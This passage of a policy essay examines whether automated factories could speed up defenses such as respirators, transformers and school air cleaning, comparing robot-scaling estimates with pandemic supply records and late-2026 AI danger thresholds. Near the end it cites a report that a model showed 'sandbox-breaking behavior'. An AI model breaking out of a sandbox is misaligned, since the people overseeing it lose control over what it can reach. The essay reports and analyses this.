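Converting plants adds a lot of output at once, without waiting for repeated doublings. A plant the size of Ford's in Louisville, converted to make humanoids, could produce about 270,000 a year at Denain and Rivière's density. Added to the 50,000 forecast for 2026, that would raise world output more than sixfold, or 2.7 doublings, and the conversion might take less than a year. A second plant of that size would run into the reducer limit, so companies would have to expand the parts factories at the same time. They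 probably can't put those in a car company's spare assembly hall.

### Converting the whole car industry

In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that converting the world's car plants could produce around a billion humanoid robots a year, perhaps in under five years. Car companies make about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in total. The same weight of material would make about 1.7 billion humanoids at about 80 kilograms each, and Todd assumed that half of the capacity would carry over. Without car plants, he calculated, growing from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years at one doubling a year, though he guessed that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than past ones.

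Weight is a poor guide to how many robots a factory can make. Denain and Rivière's estimates imply that a humanoid takes up about as much factory space as a car, though it weighs about a twentieth as much, so converting every car plant in the world would give about 80 million robots a year, not a billion. A billion humanoids would also need about 2,000 times the world's current output of planetary and cycloidal reducers. But making 10 million a year would take only about an eighth of the world's car plants, so Todd's idea works well for the first tens of millions of robots.

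One reader who knew about manufacturing told Todd that the flow of materials limits a factory more often than the factory itself does. Large car plants are surrounded by suppliers that make motors, pumps and seats, and a robot needs far more precise joints than a car. The reader guessed that going from hand-built robots to mass production would take 20 years. The point about suppliers matches Epoch's finding about reducers, but 20 years looks too long for a product that companies already ship by the tens of thousands.

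Kokotajlo offered a faster guess in the LessWrong discussion of Todd's essay. If the world treated humanoids as the key to winning a war, with people still doing all the work, he expected production to rise about tenfold a year. At that rate, growing from 16,000 to 10 million would take less than three years. He called his numbers wild guesses, based on a quick look at wartime aircraft. In his reading of the data, combat plane production rose tenfold in the first year or two, then slowed to about one doubling a year. The slowdown would make sense if the early growth came from converting existing factories, which a country can do only once.

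A speaker in Asterisk's discussion of self-sufficient AI estimated that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. Growing from 16,000 robots a year to 100 million a year in that time would require output to double every 10 to 19 months, roughly as fast as Denain and Rivière expect for established robots after a demand shock. The speaker disagrees with the optimists mainly about when a working prototype will exist, and thinks current humanoids are nowhere close.

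### The first years of an automated economy

Binder's one-year doubling time applies to an economy that already makes the right mix of goods for fast growth, and the US economy doesn't. It makes a lot of consumer goods and services and relatively little of the machinery and metal that new factories need.

Binder (2026) estimates how long the change would take in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*. He begins with a simple model in which investors put a share of national output into a fully automated sector each year, and the sector reinvests everything it makes. If the sector grows at rate *g*, investors put in a share *s*, and an economy needs *v* dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, then the time until total output doubles is

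*T* = ln(1 + *gv*/*s*) ÷ *g*

Because *s* is inside the logarithm (the "ln"), the amount of investment matters relatively little. Binder finds that the economy doubles in about five years if investors put in 13 percent of US output, about what the country now spends on buildings and equipment, and in about twelve years if they put in 0.1 percent. A faster growth rate shortens the doubling time much more.

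Binder's main model uses tables for 71 US industries and assumes that robots and AI can do every job from the first day, with today's production methods. It then finds the fastest route to the fastest-growing mix of industries while people go on consuming as much as they do now. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the country makes little of either compared with what rapid growth would need. Utilities, mainly electricity, grow the slowest of the important industries, because they are already large and power plants need a lot of equipment. He treats utilities as the best single measure of the whole economy. The table gives the time until utilities' output multiplies, including the cost of robots and computing.

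| Utility output compared with today | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These figures assume that a new power plant starts working as soon as somebody pays for it. If buildings take about six months and equipment about five weeks, the first doubling takes about four years instead of 2.4, even with plants running day and night. The second doubling is faster because by then the economy has mostly shifted to making the right things. With a half-year wait and half of all output going to investment, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

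Binder finds that scrapping or reusing existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most. This is consistent with the gains from converting car plants, because a car plant resembles a robot plant and converting it raises robot output quickly. Most of the country's other buildings are homes, shops and hospitals, which people are using and which would make poor power plants.

In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth, if plants run day and night. He calls this broadly comparable to the Epoch estimates. Binder counts all the robots in existence, while Denain and Rivière count one year's output, but the figures are consistent. If companies made 5 to 10 million humanoids a year at the end of the third year and output kept growing, the total could reach 20 million about a year later.

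The model calculates the best possible plan, but real investors would make mistakes and start late. Binder acknowledges that money might take time to move and that builders would still be learning to use robots. He also notes that companies may have shifted a lot of production toward automation before AI can do every job, which would shorten the wait. He doesn't estimate which effect is larger.

Electricity supply is a reasonable measure of how fast the whole economy can grow, but a poor measure of how fast a single defense can be built. Mask makers need machinery and materials, and machinery output could double within months, so a ministry whose suppliers could get machine tools would not have to wait four years for the power supply to double. But if robots have to fit air cleaning into every school and clinic, that work would probably have to wait until there were millions of robots that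 could work in old buildings. In both estimates, that takes about three years or more after the boom begins.

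## How much of a defense's lead time is manufacturing

Robots shorten only the stages in which people make or install something. Funding and approval take as long as before, so a country with millions of capable robots could still wait a long time for a defense.

### Why fast factories save less than they seem to

Suppose a program lasts 24 months: six for funding, six for design and approval, six for tooling, four for production and two for distribution. Each stage starts when the one before it ends. If automation makes tooling and production ten times faster, those ten months shrink to one, and the program still takes 15 months. If tooling and production took no time at all, it would still take 14.

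If a share *p* of the lead time *L* becomes *k* times faster, the new lead time is

*L* × (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*)

In the illustration, *p* is 10/24, or about 42 percent. Computer designers call this rule Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much extra processors speed up a program when they can share only part of the work. Raising the speed-up from tenfold to a hundredfold would save the ministry only 27 more days. Once factories are fairly fast, *p* matters much more than their exact speed, and *p* varies widely between defenses.

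### Respirators in 2020 and 2021

Before the pandemic, machines already did most of the work of making N95s, which are disposable respirators that filter out at least 95 percent of airborne particles. Estimates of US output in 2019 range from 20 to 30 million a month. *One Year Later* (Stubblefield 2021) put output at 150 million a month by the end of 2020, but the US International Trade Commission (USITC) found late that year that demand still far exceeded supply.

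Companies already in the business expanded fastest. 3M, the largest US respirator maker, first restarted capacity that had been idle since the SARS outbreak of the early 2000s, Supply Chain Dive reported. 3M (2020) reported in May that it was making 35 million a month in the US, up from a capacity of 22 million in 2019. It expected federal contracts and its own investment to add another 61 million a month, and by December it was making 95 million a month. In the National Academies' *PPE/PPT Supply Chain and Standards During COVID-19* (2023), a 3M vice president said the company expanded quickly partly because NIOSH, the federal institute that approves respirators, had already accepted its quality plans, which made it easy to add lines. Hiring workers and getting more raw materials still took time.

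New companies had to put much more in place. The table uses USITC's figures from 2020.

| What had to be in place | Time it took | Kind of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Mask-making machines, delivered and set up | 6 months or more | Physical |
| Trained operators | 10 to 15 days | Physical |
| New machinery for filter fabric | 9 months or more | Physical |
| A new plant for elastic straps | 9 to 12 months | Physical |
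| NIOSH approval | About 3 months, longer for surgical models | Approval |
| Notice to the FDA, the medical regulator, before sale for health care | 90 days | Approval |
| Hospitals willing to buy from a newcomer | Often never | Contracts and trust |

The mask machines cost between $125,000 and nearly $300,000 each and made 25 to 50 respirators a minute, or about 1.1 to 2.2 million a month running nonstop. An extra 100 million a month would therefore have taken fewer than 100 machines and less than $30 million. But most of the machines came from Asia, where makers quoted waits of three to six months when demand jumped in March 2020.

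Filter fabric was harder to get. N95s had used less than 1 percent of US capacity for meltblown, the fine plastic fabric that does the filtering, but switching a line from other products could mean altering its machinery. The German company Reicofil, the leading maker of new lines, needed five to six months to build one. It was receiving nearly 50 requests a day for machines and fabric and turned most of them down. An automated machine shop that could build a fabric line in two weeks would have removed one of the longest physical waits, so the fabric shortage supports the view that AI will make defenses quick to build.

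Newcomers had other problems that faster machine shops wouldn't have solved. Halcyon Shades, a window-covering company near St. Louis, received an $870,000 government grant to make protective gear. Associated Press' *Efforts to make protective medical gear in U.S. falling flat* (2022) reports that two years into the pandemic the company hadn't sold any N95s, because it had struggled to get equipment, materials and approval. Angstrom Manufacturing, also in Missouri, got tired of waiting for the FDA to clear its masks and, a year after receiving a state grant, bought another business that already had clearance, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022).

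By the time many new mask makers were ready, hospitals no longer needed their masks. Hospitals had 23 days' worth of N95-type masks in stock during the surges of 2020 and 200 days' worth by March 2021, according to FreightWaves' *Dozens of US mask makers say they’re about to shut down*. Many also had long-term contracts with established suppliers and distrusted unfamiliar brands after a wave of fraud. Stubblefield notes that the government restricted N95 exports until the end of June 2021 and that Facebook and Google banned ads for them, so the new makers had few other places to sell.

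About 70 percent of the mask companies that started during the shortage have since closed, and US output of N95 and surgical masks fell by more than 90 percent between 2021 and 2023. Becker's Hospital Review's *N95, surgical mask production drops 90% in 2 years* takes these figures from The Wall Street Journal. It also reports that the government gave $1.5 billion to companies building factories for protective gear, and that many of those factories were running below capacity or still unfinished.

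Fear that demand will collapse after an emergency slows manufacturers' response to it. Prestige Ameritech, a Texas mask maker, expanded during the 2009 flu pandemic without any guarantee of later orders and ran into financial trouble when the pandemic ended. USITC found that companies hesitated to invest in 2020 because they feared a similar collapse. Robots that can switch to another product would reduce this fear, since a factory could go back to making something else when mask orders stopped. Guaranteed purchases would reduce it today.

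### Vaccine plants that stood ready and failed

Faster factories would have sped up COVID-19 vaccination more in 2021 than in 2020. Companies had made doses during the trials, so the first Americans vaccinated were waiting mainly for trial results, while everyone after them was waiting for factories to make more doses.

The United States had tried to prepare plants in advance. In 2012 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set up a program with three sites to make vaccines and drugs quickly in an emergency. Before the pandemic, HHS paid them to make small batches of drug ingredients for other manufacturers, and in 2020 it paid more to reserve their capacity for large-scale production. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), the sites struggled to produce reliably at that scale. Quality control was poor, and one site shut down after cross-contamination.

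An internal HHS review blamed a lack of regular work. The buildings and equipment existed, but neither HHS nor private companies had placed enough orders for the staff to become good at large-scale production. HHS had no dedicated money for such orders and had trouble attracting outside customers. In this case, a lack of funding and contracts caused what later looked like a manufacturing problem.

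Automation might help a standby plant keep its skills, because software retains procedures when workers leave. But making vaccines means growing or assembling delicate biological material, and a plant that has never run at full scale may have undiscovered contamination problems. An automated plant would probably also need regular production runs to find them, and those runs would need funding every year. GAO reported that HHS had no lasting source of funds for the program that replaced the three sites. In 2022, HHS officials said they had half the contracting staff they needed. HHS has since written procedures for tracking such risks, and GAO considers its recommendation implemented, but the procedures don't provide annual funding.

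### Large transformers

For transformers, manufacturing accounts for most of the wait. Generator step-up transformers, which connect power plants to the grid, took an average of 143 weeks to arrive in 2024 and more than 160 weeks by early 2026, according to ColoradoBiz. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) reports waits of up to four years. In 2020 large units still arrived within months, so building one probably takes less than a year. About two years of the roughly three-year wait would then be spent waiting for a factory slot, steel or copper.

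The supply of power transformers fell about 30 percent short of US demand in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in an article by the law firm Foley & Lardner. The shortfall was about 10 percent for the smaller transformers that serve streets and neighborhoods. Buyers have turned to foreign manufacturers. Kitco's *US power transformer buyers scramble for imports, factory slots* (2026) reports that four US companies signed contracts worth $769 million with Turkey's Astor Enerji for transformers that it will ship between 2026 and 2028. It also reports that a US utility ordered $312 million worth from South Korea's LS Electric in November 2025, with deliveries starting in 2027. Even with money and signed contracts, the buyers faced waits of a year or more.

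Manufacturers' investment decisions are the main delay outside the factory. Prices of large transformers in the US have risen 79 percent, according to BloombergNEF figures in Megaproject, and manufacturers have started to expand. Hitachi Energy announced more than $1 billion of investment, including a plant in South Boston, Virginia, that should open in 2028. Siemens is putting $421 million into a factory in Charlotte. The companies might have started these plants years ago if they had been confident that the orders would last.

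Automated industry could greatly shorten the wait for transformers. Utilities already know how to install and run them, and regulators don't have to spend months testing whether they are safe for human bodies. The remaining obstacle is the long wait for specialized factory equipment, so automation would also have to reach the companies that make it.

Government policy could lengthen the wait for transformers. NIAC regards dependence on foreign transformers and core steel as a national security risk, and its top priority is more domestic production. That may be sensible, but a country that refuses foreign transformers before its own plants open will wait longer. Foley & Lardner point out that waits also vary with the manufacturer, size, voltage and specifications, so a utility that accepts a standard design may get a transformer sooner than one that insists on its own.

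### Air cleaning in schools

US school districts could spend their pandemic emergency money on ventilation. They had spent nearly $60 billion through the 2021–22 school year, according to GAO. About a fifth went to physical and mental health, a category that included ventilation. CMM's *Schools Prioritizing Federal Funds to Improve Air Quality* describes the spending plans of 5,004 districts, which set aside $5.5 billion for air filtration, heating and cooling, more than for anything else except staff.

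By April 2023, three years into the pandemic, about 34 percent of districts had upgraded or replaced their heating and ventilation systems, according to a government survey cited in The Dispatch's *The New School Closures*. The share of schools with better air may have been smaller, because a district could presumably count itself after upgrading one building. Before the pandemic, GAO found that 41 percent of districts needed to update or replace these systems in at least half their schools.

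Some of the delay was physical. An association of school business officials reported that heating and ventilation, window, door and roof projects were running 10 to 15 months late, according to K-12 Dive. The Warden district in Washington State began replacing its heating and cooling equipment in February 2022 and expected to finish that August. The work was still unfinished the following April, more than twice as long as planned, because equipment and products arrived late and the contractor was short of staff. Automated factories and robot installers could in principle have removed the extra months. They could also have shortened the original six-month schedule, though probably by less, since crews would still have had to work in someone else's building, which was often in use.

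The other delays came from decisions about spending and state approval. In 2021 the Milwaukee School Board voted down a $140 million plan to air-condition 28 schools and spent the money on things like hazard pay and tutoring. Districts often postpone building work because they would rather pay for teaching. K-12 Dive quotes a specialist who thought three years could be tight for some upgrades even in normal times. K-12 Dive also reported that California approved spending proposals when districts justified them with data on students' academic results and behavior, and a district that wanted cleaner air might have had little such data.

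An air-cleaning program therefore needs thousands of separate owners to agree to installation. AI could help each school board write its application, survey its buildings and compare bids, but the board would still have to vote. A national law requiring cleaner air in schools would replace many of these local votes with one, but legislators would need time to pass it.

### What builders do without robots

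Construction has a poor record of getting faster. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that value added per US construction worker was about 40 percent lower in 2020 than in 1970, while workers in the economy as a whole became far more productive. To check whether faulty price data explained the decline, they also looked at homes built per worker, which had fallen or at best stagnated over several decades. Builders gained better machines and software over this period, so better tools alone may not speed up ordinary building work.

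Permits can take longer than construction. Federal environmental impact statements, which agencies prepare for projects likely to do significant environmental harm, took an average of four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, according to the White House Council on Environmental Quality. Congress has since set a two-year limit. Most physical defenses, such as a mask line in an existing factory or a filter in a classroom, wouldn't need a statement, though a new power line or a mine for transformer copper might.

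AI data centers show how quickly people can build when the owner has money and is in a hurry. xAI says it built its first Colossus data center in Memphis, with 100,000 advanced chips, in 122 days in 2024. It saved time by moving into an empty factory and bringing in its own gas turbines for electricity. The county didn't issue an air permit for the turbines until the following year, and local opponents objected strongly. The company could build this fast without robots because it controlled the site, expected to lose money on every day of delay, and didn't wait for a utility to build a new connection.

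A health ministry could use some of these methods for a vaccine plant, such as converting an existing building and ordering equipment before the drawings are finished. They work less well for occupied schools, where the builder has no empty site. Urgent projects also take equipment away from slower ones. Data centers made up just under 2 percent of the electrical equipment market in 2020 and could reach 40 percent in the fastest scenarios, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in ColoradoBiz. A utility that wants spare transformers for an emergency has to compete with those buyers.

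### Which parts of design and approval AI could shorten

In the 24-month example so far, AI has sped up only the factory. Much of design and approval is thinking and paperwork, which AI should do well sooner than factory work. Suppose the six months consist of two months of design, one month of preparing and reviewing documents, and a three-month test. If AI does the design and document work ten times faster, that work takes about nine days instead of three months, but the test still takes three months.

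| What changes | Length of the program |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 months |
| Tooling and production become ten times faster | 15 months |
| Design and documents also become ten times faster | 12.3 months |
| Factories stay as they are, but funding takes one month and tooling runs alongside approval | 15 months |
| All of these changes together | 6.7 months |

If a ministry found the money in a month and paid for tooling before the regulator decided, it would save as much time with today's factories as tenfold faster factories would save on their own. The tooling could be wasted, however, if the design failed its test. Combining all three changes would cut the lead time to 6.7 months, of which the test would take three and distribution two.

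How long a test must take depends on the product. A laboratory can quickly check how well a filter catches particles, so NIOSH's three-month approval probably consists mostly of paperwork, waiting and checking the manufacturer's quality plans. AI could shorten much of that. The FDA's 90-day notice is a rule, so officials could shorten it if they could do their review faster. The FDA reviewed nearly 13,500 applications for medical products between March 2020 and September 2021, according to *Personal Protective Equipment & Durable Medical Equipment*, a page from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office. AI would ease that load if officials trusted it to read the documents.

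Other tests last as long as the thing they measure, as the safety monitoring for COVID-19 vaccines did. Running an ultraviolet lamp for 10,000 hours to show that it lasts that long takes about 14 months. NIOSH spent three years studying how well old respirators held up under different storage conditions. The study ended just as COVID-19 arrived, and its results allowed the US stockpile to send out expired masks. Laboratories can sometimes speed up aging with heat, but someone still has to show that heated samples age the way stored ones do.

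AI might indirectly shorten some human trials by designing better vaccines, since fewer trials would fail and companies would have to repeat less work. But Feldman and Feldman (2025) argue in *The U.S. Cannot Prevent Every AI Biothreat—But It Can Outpace Them* that a treatment has to bind to its target, be harmless to people and be possible to manufacture at scale, and that most AI-generated candidates fail at least one of these requirements. The data that would help AI predict safety in patients is scattered, private or missing. They want the FDA to create a faster route that allows limited use of a new treatment while safety monitoring continues. Some people could then have the treatment before the test ends, at some risk to them, but the test itself would take as long as before.

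### Whether emergencies remove the slow steps

People who favor waiting have a good answer to much of this. Governments suspend ordinary rules in emergencies, as they did in 2020. Abundant factories would also let governments try many designs at once, so that one failure wouldn't delay the whole program.

Emergency powers did speed up funding and purchasing. GAO's *Defense Production Act* counted 43 contracts and agreements, initially worth about $3.9 billion, in which agencies moved medical orders to the front of the line or paid companies to expand production. Unless factories also make more, though, a government that moves its transformer order forward makes another customer wait longer. Automated factories would make the power to prioritize orders much more useful, because companies could fill the urgent order without delaying the others for long.

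Suspending approvals let in some substandard masks. The FDA allowed hospitals to use certain imported respirators that NIOSH hadn't approved. When government scientists tested more than 780 imported respirators with a shortened filter test, about 60 percent performed below US standards. The tested masks may not represent all imports, but the results show that masks obtained quickly may not protect well. An official at the national stockpile said that her staff had to judge unfamiliar products during a worldwide rush, and that some turned out to be substandard or counterfeit. The resulting distrust also hurt honest new manufacturers. A quick, reliable test that every mask had to pass would have been better than no approval at all, and governments can develop such tests without waiting for AI.

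Parallel attempts worked best for vaccines. The US government backed candidates that used several different technologies, so a problem with one was less likely to stop the others, and regulators had authorized two of them by the end of 2020. Dozens of new mask companies also made parallel attempts, but most needed the same machines, filter fabric and NIOSH approval, so adding companies lengthened the waits for all three. Automated industry would supply more machines and fabric, but companies would still wait for approval unless NIOSH also became faster.

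The school program had emergency money but no emergency power over the buildings, and districts kept making their own decisions as usual. If a disease were killing many children, parents and school boards would probably agree to almost anything, and a government could order the work. But even with crews working around the clock, plug-in purifiers are about the only air cleaning that could be put into many rooms within weeks of such an order.

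Governments also suspend rules only after they recognize an emergency. Some approvals moved quickly in 2020 because people were already dying, but a defense that has to be in place before an attack can't rely on that urgency. Before an emergency, a ministry can ask its regulators to approve a mask design. It can also agree on a short test for new suppliers and write the emergency purchase contract. In the illustration, doing all of this beforehand would remove the twelve months of funding, design and approval from the wait for masks. The remaining wait would be twelve months with today's factories and three months with factories ten times faster.

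## Which comes first, dangerous capabilities or automated industry

Fast factories could cut a well-prepared ministry's wait for masks to three months, but only if the factories exist before anyone needs the masks. The ministry therefore has to judge when AI will be able to help someone cause mass harm and when automated industry will be able to take its order. The evidence on the first question is better, because AI companies test new models for dangerous capabilities and publish some of the results.

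### Where the danger thresholds stood in late 2026

The clearest change has been in cyberattack capabilities. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety rules, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. A model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new attack on such a system when given only a general goal.

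About eight weeks later, OpenAI released a second model that meets the threshold, this time a cheap one for routine work such as copying invoices into accounting software. It costs half as much as the model it replaced, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), and OpenAI sells it to ordinary subscribers. OpenAI kept Astra's safeguards in place, so customers shouldn't be able to use the model for attacks without getting around those safeguards.

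Those safeguards don't cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) estimates from past trends that open-weight models lag the best models by about eight months. If that lag holds, a model with Astra's abilities could be free to download by about May 2027.

AI's hacking ability is the strongest evidence that a dangerous capability has already arrived, but it has little bearing on masks or air filters. Most protection against cyberattack is software, which AI already helps to write. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a model for vetted security specialists, to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla rated as high severity, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. Physical defenses matter when an attack damages equipment. Ee and Kraprayoon think a power grid with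 good fail-safes might recover within hours, while a damaged water plant could take days. If an attack destroyed large transformers, the utility would face the usual wait of years for new ones.

The biological and chemical thresholds matter more for a mask order, and Anthropic uses two. Roughly, a model reaches CB-1 if it could help someone make a known kind of weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare expertise needed to create a new one. Anthropic treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. When it released Mythos 5.1 in September, it again judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, and it made the same judgment about Mythos 5.2 in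 November.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the AI blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's results from one of the exercises behind the November judgment. Specialists had 16 hours to write reports on set scenarios with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5, a September model. Of the 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. The exercise tested reading, analysis and planning, so it doesn't show whether anyone could have carried out the plans.

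It is also unclear what test result would have led Anthropic to conclude that Mythos 5.2 had reached CB-2. thezvi agreed that it hadn't, but wanted Anthropic to say what higher score would have counted. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted that the judgment depended heavily on tests that need many human participants. Such tests take time to organize, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 only ten weeks after Mythos 5.1. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR's reviewers knew of dated from May. A ministry that waits for a company to announce CB-2 could therefore get its warning late.

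In September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development," according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. This shows that a company can catch some misuse of a model it runs itself, but not how much the model would have helped or how many other people went unnoticed.

### A trial with laboratory novices

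Researchers have to watch people in a laboratory to learn whether AI helps with the physical part of the work. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomized trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks. Some could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. The whole series was completed by 5.2 percent of the AI group and 6.6 percent of the internet-only group.

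These percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, a trial of this size would more often than not have failed to show a statistically clear difference even if AI had doubled the success rate. Hong and colleagues' secondary estimate, which pooled results from the individual tasks, suggested that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the range of uncertainty included no benefit.

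The trial is still good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. That fits the view that the need for hands-on skill protects people for a while after AI can give expert advice. The trial is much weaker evidence about trained scientists, who already have the skill and may lack only specialized knowledge.

The models in the trial were also more than a year old by late 2026, and results like this can go out of date quickly. For example, Cotra told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that a randomized trial by METR had found that AI tools made software developers slower, though she didn't expect that to last. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first covers individual developers and the second a whole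 company's progress. Laboratory skill may also improve more slowly than programming, because AI can't practice it on a computer, but a trial of 2025 models still isn't a reliable forecast for 2028.

### How close AI is to automating its own research

How soon crunch time begins depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. METR estimates a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a range of 1.62 to 2.28, according to thezvi. Anthropic's threshold for this kind of risk is a twofold speed-up. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached it, but thezvi objected that METR's range made it impossible to be confident of that.

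The day after the release, Anthropic updated its IPO filing to say that it had met the threshold, because its rules count expected progress as well as progress already made. A doubling in speed is still far from full automation. METR thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's research, although the model solved most of a set of research tasks that each represented about a month of unpublished academic work.

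Forecasts of the next step are hard to compare because people mean different things by the same words. Cotra described a 2024 panel of about ten people, mostly investors and technologists. Seven or eight of them thought it more likely than not that AI would be able to do everything humans can do by 2030. But eight also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she pressed some of them, they fell back on a much weaker idea of AGI.

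Cotra forecasts that AI will beat the best experts at remote work in the early 2030s. In August 2026, Binder thought that current systems were not close to AGI, and mentioned that he had tried and failed to automate his own job. Neither view rules out AI gaining a dangerous capability sooner, because an AI could give an attacker valuable help with biology while still being poor at animation or grantmaking.

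### A rough range for the gap

None of these writers directly forecasts the gap between dangerous biological help and automated industry, but their estimates can be combined. The table shows the time from when that help becomes available to when companies make millions of capable robots a year.

| Part of the gap | Short case | Long case | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger arrives before AI matches the best experts | 0 years | 3 years | An assumption, since CB-2 was already uncertain in 2026 |
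| AI matches the best experts, then robots become capable | 1 year | 2 years | Cotra's guess, which she holds loosely |
| Robots become capable, then output reaches millions a year | 1.5 years | 3 years | Denain and Rivière's three years, halved in the short case because AI might run the expansion |
| Total | 2.5 years | 8 years | |

The long case is probably too long, because Cotra's one to two years is her estimate of when AI would control enough machines to make more of itself, and it may already include some of the manufacturing counted again in the next row. But the short case halves the time to build factories and parts plants, and no past example supports that. A gap of three to five years seems reasonable for planning defenses that need very large numbers of robots, such as fitting air cleaning into old buildings.

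Denain and Rivière's scenario, in which demand surges at the end of 2027, gives a similar answer. If an AI crossed CB-2 in 2027, the gap would be three to four years. They also worked with the forecasting website Metaculus to release questions about the future of robotics. A ministry could follow the forecasts to see whether the expected date for robots is changing.

Masks need fewer robots, and a supplier could increase output with AI-directed workers instead. Suppose dangerous capabilities arrive up to three years before AI matches the best experts in every field, and this way of working takes one to three years after that match to spread through factories. The gap would then be one to six years. There could also be no gap, because a factory manager can use AI to train and direct workers before it reaches that level, so some mask makers might complete the change before the dangerous capabilities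 arrive.

Most of these figures are longer than Cotra's 12-month crunch time. If crunch time is that short, AI could become too powerful to control before people have large numbers of robots. Estimates based on how quickly human managers build factories would then be of very little use, as would a ministry's plan to order from those factories.

### Who gets the first machines

The first automated factories will have many possible customers, including the investors whom Binder expects to bid up prices early in the boom. He also points out that the machine tools needed to build more robots are scarce. Toolmakers use the same machines to cut molds for respirators, so a ministry buying respirators would compete with robot companies for these tools. Idle factories would restart as prices rose, which should help supply simple goods.

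Higher prices alone wouldn't stop a government from expanding mask production. In 2020, the machines to make an extra 100 million N95s a month would have cost less than $30 million. Even if the boom tripled that price, a rich country could easily afford them. The main problem would be the wait for machines, but a government can use emergency powers to move its order forward.

The boom would hinder air cleaning more. Installing it takes construction workers and electricians, whom robot and chip companies would also want for their new plants. The buyers are often school boards and hospitals with fixed budgets, which can't outbid companies that expect a new factory to pay for itself within a year. Large transformers would also be harder to get, because data centers already compete for them and an AI boom would increase that demand.

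Armies would also want the machines. Binder argues that a country with automated industry could outproduce its rivals in every kind of weapon without needing defense workers, so even a country with few people could become a major military power. A government that believed this would have good reason to use its early machines to make weapons. It might still make masks, since they take so little of an economy's output, but officials would have to argue for them against competing military demands.

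Drones could become a threat before automated industry has built many defenses. Denain and Rivière expect drone makers to respond to sudden demand faster than humanoid makers, because drone production depends less on specially built factories. The first big gains from an industrial boom could therefore include weapons. Drone makers could be producing hundreds of millions of drones a year before robots have fitted filters in many schools.

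Robots could also help attackers directly by supplying some of the practical skill that most beginners in the novice trial lacked. Robot makers might prevent this by blocking certain tasks and monitoring how customers use their machines, but if a ministry waits for robots to build defenses, some attacks may be easier by the time the robots arrive.

### Whether defenders can buy the best AI

Access to AI could be another obstacle. Cotra discussed the possibility that a company with a large lead might keep its best systems for itself, or might charge outside buyers a very high price because it could use the same chips to build even better AI. But she doesn't expect this at first. She bets that the leading companies will be within about a month of one another when crunch time begins, so they will have to sell to stay competitive.

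Cotra was much less sure about what would happen later. If two companies grow at the same steady rate, the leader stays ahead by the same proportion. If growth speeds up as AI improves itself, a company that reaches each stage first pulls further ahead and has less need to sell anything. Investors might resist a plan that gave up current profits, though she thinks they would have less influence if competitors were far behind.

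So far, prices support her bet. OpenAI sells GPT-6.1 Terra for $1 per million input tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Mythos 5.2 at $8 per million, less than the version before it. Binder expects that even if the first AGI cost as much as a human worker, it would cost a fraction of that within a year. A mask maker planning a production line probably doesn't need the best model and could wait for the price to fall.

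Rules about dangerous uses already restrict some defenders more than prices do. Fable 5.2, the version of Anthropic's model that anyone can buy, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model. An organization that wants the unrestricted version, Mythos, must apply through a verification program, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). These limits should make little difference to someone designing a respirator, but they could slow a vaccine developer that hasn't been verified. Anthropic has been easing the limits, and its early tests found about 40 percent fewer biology blocks than with the previous version.

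Governments can also cut off access. According to Binder, the United States temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. A foreign health ministry that had planned to rely on American AI for its defenses would have had no control over how long the restrictions lasted.

A buyer with permission and money may still be unable to use the AI well. Ee and Kraprayoon make this point about cyberdefense, where hospitals, utilities and ports often lack the staff to supervise a new AI tool or fit it into systems that must keep running. Training such staff can take years. Hospitals and utilities would also need to plan air cleaning and order spare equipment, and they would probably have the same trouble using AI for those jobs.

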